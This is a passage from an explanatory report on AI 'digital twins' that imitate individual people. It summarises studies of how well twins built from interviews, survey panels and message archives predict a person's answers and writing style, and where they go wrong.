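| Correlation between attitudes and political ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
| Excess of earnings-maximizing choices in the games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

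The median share closed is 53.5 percent. For the last measure, the value for people is the difference between their own two rounds.

Some of these distortions matter even to someone who cares only about her own twin. Real people's attitudes correlate with their political ideology at 0.26, but the combined twins' attitudes correlate at 0.38. If Nora is a liberal who supports the death penalty, her twin is too likely to answer that she opposes it.

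The experimental effects matter more to researchers. In one experiment, participants read about a nursing-home employee who had switched patients' medication, either by accident or on purpose, and then chose whether to do a task about blaming the employee. Both the people and the twins chose the task more often when the act was deliberate, but the difference was about twice as large for the combined twins as for the people. A researcher who planned a study from the interview twins' results would recruit 3 to 20 participants per condition, but the effects in people require 21 to 145. These ranges exclude one experiment that had almost no effect in people.

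Fine-tuning on interviews and survey answers raised the median share of the gap closed to 69 percent. It also brought the median size of the experimental effects down to the human level, but the model had trained on other participants' responses to the same five experiments, and it predicted no effect in one of them. Fine-tuning did not fix the predictions for the games, where the model had the lowest average error, 0.24, because it gave nearly everyone the same answer.

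### Forty-six people and 25 dilemmas

Daniel's invitation is more like the games than like most survey questions, because Nora has to choose between things she cares about. Su, Liu and Hu tested choices of this kind in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026). A language model interviewed 46 adults in writing for about an hour each. It asked one open question on each of ten fixed psychological domains, then three to five follow-up questions based on the person's answers, and then wrote a summary.

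The participants then answered 25 everyday dilemmas that the researchers had adapted from published experiments in moral and social psychology. The dilemmas had no correct answer, and most offered three or four courses of action. GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, predicted each person's answers from different parts of the interview.

| What the model had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 39.2% |
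| Answers to the ten core questions | 39.5% |
| Full interview | 40.0% |
| Interviewer's summary | 38.8% |
| Majority baseline, with no model | 40.7% |

Interviewing Nora for an hour would have helped her twin get less than one more answer right in a hundred, and a list of the most popular answers would have done slightly better. With only 46 people, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but the confidence intervals rule out improvements of more than about three points. In the Stanford study, twins based on interviews scored nine points higher than those based on demographics, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the two studies.

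### Two audits of the missing evidence

A prediction could be wrong because the interview never covered the relevant point, or because the model failed to use what the interview did cover. Su and colleagues ran two audits to find out which, covering the 17 dilemmas with separate options. The model made 782 predictions on these dilemmas for 46 people, and 453 were wrong.

In the first audit, Claude Opus 5.5 received the transcript, the person's answer, the wrong prediction and the reasons the predicting model had given. It first checked whether the transcript contained anything that would shift a careful reader towards or away from one of the options. If so, it checked whether the predicting model had cited that evidence. If the evidence had been cited, it classified the mistake as either a failure to combine several passages or a bad inference from a single one.

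For 85 percent of the errors, the auditor found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. The predicting model overlooked useful evidence in 4 percent of errors, failed to combine it in another 4 percent and reasoned badly from it in 7 percent. When it reasoned badly, the model tended to assume that people would follow rules, keep the peace and honour every obligation, but they had in fact been pragmatic or had walked away.

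When Claude examined 60 correct predictions in the same way, it found evidence for 63 percent of them, compared with 15 percent of the wrong ones. But Claude knew the right answers, which may have made it easier to see evidence for a correct prediction than for a wrong one. Su and colleagues therefore ran a second audit in which Claude saw only the transcript and the dilemma, and had to decide whether the transcript contained relevant evidence and which option that evidence favoured.

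The blind audit found relevant evidence in the interviews for 52 percent of the 782 cases, but an explicit statement about the kind of situation in the dilemma for only nine cases. Predictions made with the full interview were barely more accurate where the auditor had found evidence (43 percent) than where it had not (41 percent). Where there was evidence, the option it seemed to favour was the person's real choice 35 percent of the time, so following it would have been less accurate than guessing the majority answer, which was right in 48 percent of the same cases.

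No human checked the audits. A second model from a different company repeated both and reached the same conclusions. It found no distinguishing evidence for 90.5 percent of the errors, a higher share than the first model found. I would treat the percentages as rough, but the blind audit is hard to dismiss because hindsight could not have influenced it.

### Traits and decision policies

Su and colleagues conclude that interviews like theirs bring out "traits, not decision policies". A trait is a general tendency, such as being conscientious or disliking attention, while a decision policy determines how someone resolves a particular trade-off. Nora's dislike of public speaking and her evenings with her father are both relevant to Daniel's invitation, but they don't show whether she would make an exception for him. Her policy might be to give up an evening for a close friend but not for a colleague,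 and an interviewer would have to ask about a very similar situation to learn that.

The same transcripts did contain information about personality. Su and colleagues had the model make two guesses at each person's Myers-Briggs type, one of 16 categories in a popular personality questionnaire. At least one guess matched a type the person had reported for 33 percent of participants when the model used the ten core answers, and for 54 percent when it also used the follow-up questions. This is weak evidence by itself, since the types are coarse and many people were unsure of theirs. The follow-ups made almost no difference on five standard personality traits and brought no similar improvement on the dilemmas.

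The Stanford results and these can both be right, because the tasks depend on different information. The Stanford interviewer asked about work, health, money, religion and politics, and the survey covered many of the same subjects. Knowing someone's politics also helps predict their answers to dozens of survey questions. The dilemmas involve conflicts between values that most people hold, so knowing that Nora holds both values helps little in predicting her choice. Accordingly, the interviews contained explicit evidence for 10.5 percent of the survey answers but only about 1 percent of the dilemmas, though the comparison is only approximate because the two teams used different labelling rules. Park and colleagues' interviews also failed on the paid games, which resemble the dilemmas more closely than the survey does.

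The shorter interview is probably not the main reason for Su and colleagues' result, because the Stanford twins kept most of their advantage even with four fifths of the transcript missing.

A bigger uncertainty is how stable the dilemma answers were, because Su and colleagues compared their predictions with a single round of answers. If the participants would have changed half of their choices two weeks later, there was little individual signal for any interview to capture, and the 40 percent accuracy would look less like a failure. Nora's agent still couldn't predict her answer, but the remedy would be different, because better questions can uncover a policy she has, whereas the agent can only ask her about a choice if she wavers on it.

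### Similar questions help more than follow-ups

Two studies found that adapting interview questions to the person did not make twins more accurate than using a fixed list. In the smaller comparison, 26 of Su and colleagues' participants also answered four fixed follow-up questions, including one about a forced compromise and one about a rule they had broken. Predictions based on the adaptive follow-ups were right 40.2 percent of the time and those based on the fixed ones 39.4 percent, a difference well within the margin of error.

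Deng and colleagues ran the larger comparison and pre-registered their analysis before collecting the data. They interviewed homeowners about replacing windows and doors, randomly assigning each person to either an AI interviewer that asked follow-up questions or a fixed set of questions. Both groups answered aloud. The final sample had 139 people in the AI interviewer group and 154 in the fixed-question group. Each person then rated two advertising mailers and two commercials and ranked two sets of marketing claims, none of which had come up in the interview.

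People said more to the AI interviewer than in response to the fixed questions, averaging 952 words against 609, and the researchers found 238 distinct customer needs in its interviews against 188 in the others. But the twins were about equally accurate with either kind of interview, scoring 0.743 on distance-based accuracy for the ratings with the adaptive interviews and 0.742 with the fixed questions. A company would therefore have reason to pay for the follow-ups to learn what its customers care about, but not to predict a particular customer's reaction.

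Twins given only demographics scored about 0.73, slightly below both of the other kinds. The interviews may not account for all of the improvement, since the fuller personas also included questionnaires on traits such as price consciousness. The main comparison also lacks an item-mean baseline, so it is unclear how much of the 0.74 reflects the individual customer.

When Deng and colleagues also showed the twin how the person had responded to one commercial, it predicted their ratings of the other commercial better, and the same was true of the mailers. Accuracy rose from 0.743 to 0.787, more than three times the gain from the interview and questionnaires together. Part of this gain may be calibration, because one set of ratings shows how generously the person rates. The rankings, which can't benefit from that, did not clearly improve.

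Accuracy seems to be limited even with ideal information. When the researchers gave the twins the person's own explanation of the response they had to predict, accuracy on the ratings reached only 0.815. In explaining their responses, people tended to react to what they saw in a mailer, while their twins gave more deliberate reasons and drew on details from the interview.

Su and colleagues suggest replacing general self-description with brief scenarios that resemble the decisions an agent will face, and asking what people did in the past instead of what they would ideally do. Their own fixed questions already did some of this without improving accuracy, so the scenarios probably need to resemble the agent's decisions more closely. For Nora's agent, that would mean asking her about the last few invitations she turned down, who sent them and what she said.

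### Eleven hours of interviews

Longer interviews might eventually cover enough situations by chance. *InterviewSim* (Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23,536 existing interviews with 1,000 public figures, averaging 11.5 hours per person and containing 671,424 questions and answers in all. The researchers built each person's twin from the oldest 80 percent of their interviews and tested it on the newest 20 percent. The main comparison covers 30,355 test questions for 100 people with especially large archives.

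These twins have an advantage that Nora's would not, because the training data of the underlying model, GPT-4.1, included text about the people they imitate. Given only a name, the model correctly answered 85.9 percent of multiple-choice questions about the person's statements. With 1,000 earlier answers in its prompt, it reached 89.3 percent.

For open answers, three other models rated how closely the content of the twin's reply matched the real one, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 3 means moderate overlap. When the twin had only the person's name, the three models' average ratings were 3.27, 2.21 and 2.60. Retrieving the 100 most relevant earlier exchanges raised them to 3.52, 2.61 and 2.94. These averages still fall short of a close match, even though the twin had hours of the person's own words to draw on.

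The best way to use the interviews depended on what the researchers measured. Retrieval better preserved the person's apparent personality, while putting 1,000 earlier answers in the prompt in chronological order led to fewer contradictions of known facts. According to one judge, 12.4 percent of replies contradicted known facts with the chronological answers, compared with 14.9 percent with retrieval and 19.9 percent with only the person's name. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the interviews. It picked up how people talked but got more facts wrong than models that had the interviews in their prompts.

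## What large survey panels show about individual accuracy

The Stanford interviews are not public, so other researchers cannot build twins from them. The most comprehensive public dataset for building twins is Twin-2K-500, which Toubia and colleagues collected online in early 2025. Of the 2,509 Americans who completed the first of its four sessions, 2,058 completed all four. Each of these 2,058 people answered more than 500 questions and was paid $37 in total.

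Toubia and colleagues gave the twins 16 experiments on biases in judgement without showing them the participants' answers, and had the participants repeat the experiments in the fourth session. The twins reached a distance-based accuracy of about 0.72, which is 88 percent of the participants' agreement with their own earlier answers. This looks slightly better than the Stanford study's well-known 85 percent. But this first test did not include twins built only from demographic facts, so it could not show how much the hundreds of other answers contributed.

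### Nineteen new studies of the same people

Peng and colleagues (*Science Advances*, 2026) invited the panel back between April and June 2025 for 19 further studies, and 1,784 members took part. The 23 researchers drew the questions from their own fields and registered 164 outcomes in advance. They asked, for example, whether people accept hiring by algorithm or would share a misleading news story. Each person's twin then answered the same versions of the questions. The twins ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, with about 128,000 characters of the person's earlier answers in the prompt.

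| What the model had | Accuracy (distance) | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full persona | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| No persona | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

On a seven-point scale, an accuracy of 0.748 means the twin's answers are off by 1.5 points on average. Removing the whole persona increases the average error by less than a tenth of a point. The difference in accuracy between using the full persona and using only the demographic facts is so small that it could be due to chance.

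The full persona has a clearer advantage over demographics in ranking people, and its correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes. But a correlation of 0.197 is weak, about as strong as the one between height and intelligence. If answers followed a bell curve, twins with this correlation would put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses.

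The twins were not especially good at predicting the group either. Their average answer differed from the real people's average by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues estimate that this makes it about as reliable as the average of ten real respondents.

Correlations were higher for questions about cognitive skills, technology and social life. They were lower for politics, and for questions where one answer makes a better impression than the others, because the twins tended to choose that answer.

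### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues then looked for patterns in the errors. They had not registered predictions about these patterns, so this analysis was exploratory.

They call one pattern insufficient individuation, which means that twins stay too close to the base model. The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answers were on average 0.175 away from those of the model with no persona, but 0.252 away from those of its own person. A rough check suggests that this comparison is fair, although noise in people's answers would keep even an excellent twin some distance from them. In Twin-2K-500, people's repeated answers were about 0.18 apart, and the base model's answers in the new studies were about 0.27 away from the people's. A twin that matched its person as closely as people match their own earlier answers would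 therefore have been closer to that person than to the base model.

Stereotyping is the second distortion. The full-persona twins' answers were only 0.132 away from those of twins given only demographic facts, so adding hundreds of answers to the persona changed the twins' responses very little. Some similarity is inevitable, since the full persona includes the same demographic facts and both kinds of twin run on the same model. The additional answers did help somewhat, since the full-persona twins correlated better with people.

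Peng and colleagues tested for representation bias, meaning that some groups get worse twins than others, by training a machine-learning model to predict each twin's accuracy from 61 demographic indicators. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views, or moderate religious attendance. The result for moderates may occur because twins tend to give answers near the middle, where moderates' answers already are. The new studies had no retest, so some of the differences could come from groups whose own answers are less consistent.

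The evidence for ideological bias comes from 31 broader comparisons between the twins and the people. The twins were more likely to say that people are fair and can be trusted, and more willing to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare. They also accepted algorithmic hiring more readily, found targeted advertising less intrusive and reported using Netflix and TikTok less. They rated ideas as less creative when told that a human had produced them. For an agent, errors in the same direction are more worrying than scattered ones, because if thousands of users let their twins answer a consultation on hiring software, the result would look like public support for it.

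The last distortion is hyper-rationality, meaning that twins tend to be better informed and more logical than the people they imitate. In two of the studies, which had questions with correct answers, the twins showed nearly perfect knowledge. In another study, the twins showed neither the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular, nor the compromise effect, in which people favour the middle option.

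The twins could show a bias when the experiment was famous, though. People tend to stay with the option that applies if they do nothing, which psychologists call a default effect. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic version of the experiment and none in a new version. The model had probably learned the published result during training, so a twin can seem to share its user's biases when it is only reproducing published findings.

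These errors are hard to anticipate. Peng and colleagues asked 68 experts, mostly academics and managers, to predict the results of five experiments. The average effect among people fell within the range of the experts' predictions in all five experiments, but the effect among twins fell outside it in three.

### Stable answers that the twins miss

The correlation of 0.197 might be low because people's answers are mostly noise. Participants in the mega-study answered each question only once, so its data cannot rule this out. Ahn and colleagues went back to Twin-2K-500, where the same people had answered 49 suitable questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. They split the variation around the item means into the parts introduced earlier and estimated how much of each part the twins captured.

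| Part of people's answers | Share of the variation around item means | How much of it the twins captured |
|---|---|---|
| Person-by-item signal | 54.8% | about a tenth |
| Person signal | 6.4% | about a third |
| Noise | 38.8% | none is predictable |

The stable share of the variation is 61.2 percent, which is also the highest de-meaned R² a predictor could reach. The twins reached 5.28 percent, and most of the variation they missed was stable. People's own earlier answers to the same questions captured 58 percent of the person-by-item signal, even though those answers are noisy too.

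The item means also beat the twins on ordinary accuracy, measured from 0 to 100. In Twin-2K-500, using the average of other participants' answers as the prediction for each person scored 75.6, while the twins scored 72.7. In the mega-study, the scores were 76.9 and 75.8. The same happened in two other datasets, including the political survey that Argyle and colleagues used for their silicon samples.

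The same panel produced both an encouraging result and a discouraging one because the studies measured accuracy differently. In a reconstruction of the test by Toubia and colleagues, the twins reach 89 percent of retest accuracy, but predicting the mean answer to each item reaches 92.6 percent. Peng and colleagues used a correlation that item means cannot raise, and the apparent success disappeared. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports the same problem with personality questionnaires, where many models achieved low average errors while staying close to what people in general would answer, with GPT-4 a limited exception.

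There is a further reason why the twins lose to the item means. Suppose that predictions correlate with the real answers at r. The squared error is smallest when

spread of the predictions = r × spread of the real answers

When predictions correlate with people's answers at only about 0.2, they are most accurate if they vary about a fifth as much as the answers do. The mega-study twins varied 63 percent as much, which is less than a real crowd but still too much for predicting individuals at that correlation. Widening the spread without adding information about each person makes the crowd look more realistic but the individual predictions less accurate.

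### Richer personas, other models and fine-tuning

The twins contained some information about individuals. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned each mega-study twin's predictions to another participant, de-meaned R² fell from 4.44 percent to at most 0.036 percent. It also rose with richer personas, from 0.10 percent with no persona to 2.19 percent with demographics and 4.44 percent with the full persona. Even the full persona left most of the stable signal unexplained.

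Changing the model did not help. GPT-5, DeepSeek and two versions of Google's Gemini scored between 2.19 and 3.44 percent, below the older GPT-4.1. All of these models are old by late-2026 standards, so the result is weak evidence about the best current ones. In Peng and colleagues' tests, a persona summary about a tenth as long as the full text worked about as well, so prompt length probably did not limit the twins' accuracy.

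To test whether the records contained the missing signal, both teams trained conventional statistical models on them, together with other participants' answers to the question being predicted. Ahn and colleagues' ridge regression reached 9.0 percent in the mega-study and 15.4 percent in Twin-2K-500, two to three times the twins' scores. The records therefore contain information that the language models did not use. But 15.4 percent is only a quarter of what was stable, so much of the signal may not be in the records. Peng and colleagues came to a similar view with another method, which reached a correlation of less than 0.29 even after training on 650 people's answers.

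The same comparison can also be read in the twins' favour, because the conventional method needed answers from about 180 people to match their correlation and about 75 to match their accuracy, while the twins needed none. This makes twins useful to a company that wants a rough idea of who will like a product before it pays for a survey.

Fine-tuning on people's answers made models' predictions vary more like human answers but capture less about individuals. Peng and colleagues had trained a version of GPT-4.1 on the participants' earlier answers. According to Ahn and colleagues, this raised the spread of its predictions from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread, but reduced the person-by-item signal it captured from 4.3 to 1.7 percent of the variation around item means. In Twin-2K-500, the signal captured fell from 5.7 to 0.5 percent with fine-tuning.

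This seems to contradict the Stanford study, in which a fine-tuned model was the most accurate. The difference is probably that Park and colleagues trained theirs on other participants' answers to the target questions. A third dataset supports this reading, because training on answers to old questions did not improve predictions on new ones. Ahn and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on 170 social science studies. Its de-meaned R² was 7.57 percent on those studies but only 0.73 percent on 40 new ones, where a model without the fine-tuning scored 1.77 percent.

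In Twin-2K-500, the twins captured individual differences much better on policy questions than on unrelated ones. Ten of the 49 questions asked whether participants themselves supported particular policies, and on these the twins captured person-by-item signal worth 13.4 percent of the variation. On the 29 questions unrelated to the policy task, they captured 0.4 percent. People's answers were about equally stable in both groups, so the twins recovered roughly a quarter of the available signal on the policy questions and almost none on the unrelated ones. The personas listed each person's party and ideology, which help predict views on policy, but included nothing comparable for, say, a question about how people judge a gamble.

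### The Stanford twins pass most of the same tests

In their November 2026 revision, Park and colleagues applied the Columbia tests to their own 1,052 participants. They did not run their twins on the Columbia questions, which would have required interviewing the Columbia panel. The table shows the results for their best prompted twins, which had both the interview and the survey answers.

| Distortion | Columbia twins | Stanford twins with interview and survey answers |
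|---|---|---|
| Insufficient individuation | Closer to the base model than to the person | Matched the person on 73% of questions and the base model on 64% |
| Stereotyping | Closer to demographic twins than to the person | Matched the person on 73% and the demographic twin on 69% |
| Representation bias | Less accurate for people with less education or income | Gap between education groups of 2.7 points, against 3.5 points in people's own retest |
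| Ideological bias | Favourable to people and to technology | Almost no partisan lean, but slightly too trusting of people |
| Hyper-rationality | Too knowledgeable and logical | No improvement in the paid games |

The first row reverses the Columbia result and differs greatly from the result for simpler twins on the same panel. Twins given only demographic facts matched the base model's answer on 75 percent of questions and their own person's answer on 61 percent. When the richer twins' answers differed from the base model's, they matched the person's 67 percent of the time.

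The twins were still somewhat influenced by the base model. They agreed with it on 64 percent of questions, compared with about 57 percent for people's own second answers. Twins built from both the interview and the survey answers agreed only slightly more often with the person than with the demographic twin. Twins built from just one of these records agreed slightly more often with the demographic twin.

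Park and colleagues also suggest that any kind of prediction produces answers that vary somewhat less than people's own. The best twins' answers had 87 percent of the human spread, and the conventional decision trees, with about the same accuracy, had 85 percent. A predictor that lacks some facts about a person will tend towards common answers, whether or not it is a language model.

### Why the two panels disagree

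The choice of metric accounted for the disagreement within the Columbia data, but it probably doesn't fully explain the difference between the Columbia and Stanford results. The Stanford team scored exact matches and the Columbia team scored distances, yet the Stanford twins also do well on a correlation across people. For survey questions with ordered answers, the correlation between the best prompted twins and their people was 0.64, compared with 0.76 between people's own answers when they were retested. Park and colleagues calculated it with a method that estimates the agreement between underlying attitudes, which tends to give higher figures than an ordinary correlation. That method alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.20 and 0.64.

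Wang and colleagues found that the twins in Twin-2K-500 closely reproduced the average framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same outcomes are presented as gains or as losses. But the twins' answers had almost no relation to which people departed from that average. The twins distinguished between people best on another task, but their average effect there went in the wrong direction. A researcher who wants average effects and a user who wants to be impersonated accurately could therefore reasonably reach opposite conclusions about whether the same twins work.

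The Stanford revision also used a better base model, but that probably explains little of the difference. Its model, Claude Opus 5.5, is about 4 points more accurate on the General Social Survey than GPT-4o, the model in the original version. But it improved every kind of twin by nearly the same amount, and the twins with interview and survey answers gained only 0.2 points more than those with demographics. Rich personas therefore already added about 12 points with GPT-4o, which is older than the model behind the Columbia twins. A stronger model would probably raise the Columbia scores, but there is little reason to think that it would make the personas much more useful.

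Peng and colleagues suspect that novelty matters, since earlier tests relied on well-known surveys and experiments that the model may have seen in training. Their two default experiments show that such exposure can inflate average effects. Exposure is a less convincing explanation for individual fidelity, because published results describe what most people do and don't include Nora's answers. In Ahn and colleagues' analysis, the twins' de-meaned R² was only slightly higher on the well-known experiments of Twin-2K-500 (5.28 percent) than on the new studies (4.44 percent). The twins also failed to predict who would be generous in the Stanford games, even though these games are among the most famous in economics.

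The remaining explanation, overlap between persona and question, has the strongest evidence. The Stanford survey twins were given each person's other answers from the same survey. Claude Opus 5.5 checked those answers for 200 participants and judged that they stated the answer to 5.5 percent of the target questions and implied it for another 49 percent. The twins also did best on the questions closest to their records. Interview twins were better on facts about people's lives, and survey twins were better on attitudes. The Columbia personas contained long personality tests and measures of ability, but the new studies asked about matters such as privacy and creative ideas.

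The effect also appears within each panel, among the same participants. The Columbia twins did far better on policy questions than on others. The Stanford interview twins did well on the survey but poorly in the paid games, although the model and interviews were the same for both.

Peng and colleagues found lower correlations for political questions, even though knowing someone's party should help predict the answers. Their political studies may have asked about things that party does not predict well. One concerned opinions of people who donate to both parties. Answers in the persona on the same subject are probably not enough unless they also help predict how people differ on the new question.

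Overlap between the persona and the test questions is fair as long as the persona doesn't contain the answer itself, because inferring a new opinion from related ones is much of what a twin is for. The two teams have mostly measured different abilities, and neither result should be generalized to all twins. The Stanford result shows that a twin can extend a person's known views to neighbouring questions, while the Columbia result shows that a broad psychological profile predicts decisions in other areas poorly. To separate the explanations properly, researchers would need to build both kinds of persona for the same people and test each on both sets of questions.

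### Retirement questions for people over 50

*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026), a study of attitudes to retirement, comes close to the favourable case because its personas and test questions come from the same survey, a European panel of people over 50. The researchers simulated participants from France, Germany and Spain. Each persona contained about 175 answers on health, work, money and family, excluding the target question but including closely related ones. The researchers compared these twins with demographic twins and with a random forest, a conventional method trained on other people's answers to the target question.

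The table shows six of the 15 questions. For numerical answers, the score is the correlation across people. For categorical answers, it is an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a predictor both for being right when it predicts an answer and for finding the people who gave that answer.

| Question | Demographic twins | Survey twins | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of working full time after 63 (correlation) | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
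| Chance of living to a certain age (correlation) | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Satisfaction with life (correlation) | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Own health (F1) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Willingness to take financial risks (F1) | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Savings after two years at 10% interest (F1) | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.42 |

The survey answers improved the individual predictions on 14 of the 15 questions and made no difference on the other. The random forest still beat the survey twins on 11 of the 15. These are respectable results for Qwen3-14B, a small model that Garzón and colleagues ran on their own computers because the panel's privacy rules did not allow cloud services. The results support the idea that related records help, but the study did not test a persona of equal length about unrelated matters, so the improvement could come from the amount of information rather than its relevance. The lead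 author works for the insurer AXA, which also helped to fund the Stanford study.

The survey twins matched the overall distribution of answers better than the demographic twins on 12 of the 15 questions, and their average discrepancy was about 29 percent smaller. But they still avoided extreme answers. On a question about the likelihood of reaching a certain age, they were too hopeful for people with low expectations and not hopeful enough for people with high expectations.

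On the savings question, the twins were hyper-rational even when their personas contained a lot of financial information. Nearly all the demographic twins correctly answered that €2,000 at 10 percent interest becomes €2,420 after two years. The survey twins made a few human mistakes, such as forgetting the interest on the first year's interest, but they were still right far too often and did not reproduce people's "don't know" answers. An agent with the same habit would have trouble noticing when its user is undecided.

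## What message archives teach a model about one person

Interviews and surveys record what people tell researchers, but Nora's agent has to write to her colleagues. The closest record of how she does that is her chat history, where she accepts, refuses and postpones things every day. The archive also contains a lot of small talk and messages from friends who never agreed to take part.

### Seven friends and five strangers

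In Alan Turing's original test, a machine passes if a judge can't tell its replies from a human's. The Individual Turing Test by Guo and colleagues is stricter, because the machine has to pass for one particular person. The researchers used a volunteer's ten-year archive of 72,652 messages in 12,151 conversations. After removing repetitive replies such as bare acknowledgements, they built five "twins", or imitations of the volunteer, on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with about 7 billion weights.

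| Twin | Fine-tuned on the messages? | What the prompt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | Yes | Nothing |
| Retrieval only | No | Up to five passages found by search |
| Memory only | No | Up to five entries from a memory system |
| Fine-tuning and retrieval | Yes | Up to five passages found by search |
| Fine-tuning and memory | Yes | Up to five entries from a memory system |

The volunteer and the twins answered 60 questions. Half were about everyday matters, such as what news the volunteer had seen recently, and half were about opinions and preferences. Judges ranked the six replies to each question by how likely they were to be the volunteer's. Seven judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and none was a close relative. The other five were strangers who had only a short profile of the volunteer's work, education and demographics.

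The strangers ranked the memory-only twin's replies first most often, clearly preferring them to the real ones. The friends ranked the real replies first more often than those of even the best twin, which combined fine-tuning with memory. They found the retrieval-only and memory-only twins the least convincing. A developer who relied on strangers to choose between these twins would therefore have picked one that friends found unconvincing.

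### Why fine-tuning captures manner and retrieval captures opinions

The friends ranked the twin with both fine-tuning and retrieval above the retrieval-only twin 69 percent of the time and above the fine-tuning-only twin 61 percent of the time. They also ranked the fine-tuning-only twin above the retrieval-only twin 61 percent of the time.

Fine-tuning helped mostly with the everyday questions, while retrieval and memory helped mostly with the opinions, probably because of how often each kind of evidence occurs. Nearly every message shows how long and casual the volunteer's sentences are, so training reinforces these habits thousands of times. A remark about fantasy films might occur twice in ten years, which is too rare to change the weights much. Retrieval needs to find only one such remark, but a model without fine-tuning then phrases the reply in its own way.

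When asked about favourite films and series, the fine-tuned twin replied, "I'm into mysteries and sci-fi. What about you?" The retrieval twin's answer was longer and less personal. It chose action and fantasy and mentioned *The Lord of the Rings*. The twin that combined fine-tuning and retrieval answered, "Mostly sci-fi, like Interstellar. How about you?" The combination did well because that reply is short and specific. But the two twins with access to the records disagree about what the volunteer mostly watches, so a specific reply may still be wrong.

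Retrieval may also be bad at capturing a person's manner because it selects messages by topic. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) had models imitate an author from five sample texts. With randomly chosen samples, a program trained to recognize authors listed the right person among its top five guesses for 69 percent of the emails. This fell to 36 percent when the samples were on the same topic as the new email. Retrieval may similarly show a model what Nora has said about panels but too little of how she writes in general.

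The study had only one volunteer, so it can't show whether other people are easier or harder to imitate, or whether their friends would be as observant. Its significance tests treat the judges' rankings as independent, though only 12 people supplied them. The judges saw single replies to general questions, which are easier for a twin than keeping up a conversation or answering an invitation. A 7-billion-parameter model may also be unusually bad at copying a style from its prompt, so fine-tuning might matter less with a stronger model.

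### Messages that are too old

Guo and colleagues also varied how much history their best twin received, from the most recent year to all ten. Its replies shared more words and phrases with the volunteer's as they added years, up to about eight. After that, this overlap levelled off and then fell slightly. The researchers suggest that the oldest messages reflected outdated habits and diluted the evidence from recent ones.

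No judge ranked these versions, so the eight-year figure rests on overlap in wording and is better evidence of how long someone's phrasing stays useful than of how long their opinions do. Nora's phrasing probably changes slowly, but she gave up evening events all at once. A developer could make the search favour recent messages, so that her refusal in March ranks above her older, enthusiastic messages, but it might then miss old facts that still hold, such as the town where she grew up. Guo and colleagues leave better ways of choosing between old and new memories to future work.

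### Recognizing a reply is easier than writing it

*TwinVoice* covers far more people than the Individual Turing Test but averages only 15 to 30 earlier messages or remarks per person. Its 5,687 test cases come from Chinese microblogs, the messaging app Telegram and characters in novels. A model either picks the person's real reply from four options or writes a reply, which GPT-5 rates from 1 to 5 against the real one.

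| Source | Claude Sonnet 4, picking from four | GPT-5, picking from four | GPT-5, similarity of its own reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microblogs | 54% | 47% | 2.73 |
| Telegram | 84% | 77% | 1.63 |
| Novels | 90% | 89% | 2.03 |

Both models, which date from 2025, usually recognized the real message on Telegram, but the messages GPT-5 wrote itself were hardly similar to the real ones. The models may have recognized the real message partly because GPT-5 had generated the wrong options, and a model may notice which of four messages a human wrote. On the microblogs, the wrong options were other users' real replies, so those scores are a better guide to how faithfully a model can imitate an individual. Three human annotators, strangers who read the users' histories carefully, averaged 64 percent on 50 of the microblog cases, not much better than GPT-5's 60 percent.

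The models were best at matching people's vocabulary and opinions and worst at matching their tone and recalling personal facts, both of which matter when an agent writes to someone who knows its user.

### Reviews, blogs and emails by ordinary people

Scores for writing are also low outside chat. Wang, Tripto and colleagues tested how well language models imitate 400 everyday authors in four genres. The table shows how often the author-recognizing program included the imitated author in its top five guesses for texts by Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model.

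| Genre | Model sees only a summary of the content | Model also sees five of the author's texts | The author's real texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 88% | 92% | 95% |
| Emails | 29% | 60% | 80% |
| Online forums | 19% | 36% | 90% |
| Blogs | 20% | 44% | 96% |

The program recognized most of the journalists from a summary alone, probably because each covers particular subjects, so the apparent success with news articles is weak evidence that the examples helped. The examples did improve the imitation of emails. Imitations of forum and blog posts, the more informal genres, remained far from the authors' own writing, and raising the number of examples from two to ten made little difference.

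More recent models do not clearly do better when given only a prompt. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, gave six models three reviews by an Amazon customer and asked for a review of a different kind of product. They chose the 100 customers whose writing was most consistent, which should make imitation easier. They used an authorship model, which places texts by the same person close together, and counted an imitation as successful if it was as close to the customer's reviews as another text by the same person typically would be. GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded. Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded in 1.5 percent of attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 2.5 percent.

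Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 32.5 percent of cases, largely by copying. With a simple prompt, its reviews contained 743 sentences that exactly matched the customers' own, and a prompt that forbade copying only reduced this to 690. The customers repeated themselves word for word only 58 times between one half of their reviews and the other. Gemini also reused one customer's sentence, "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part," but replaced "fitbit" with "the developers". Reusing a phrase is harmless in a product review, but copying a phrase like "count me in" into a reply to Daniel also repeats an old decision.

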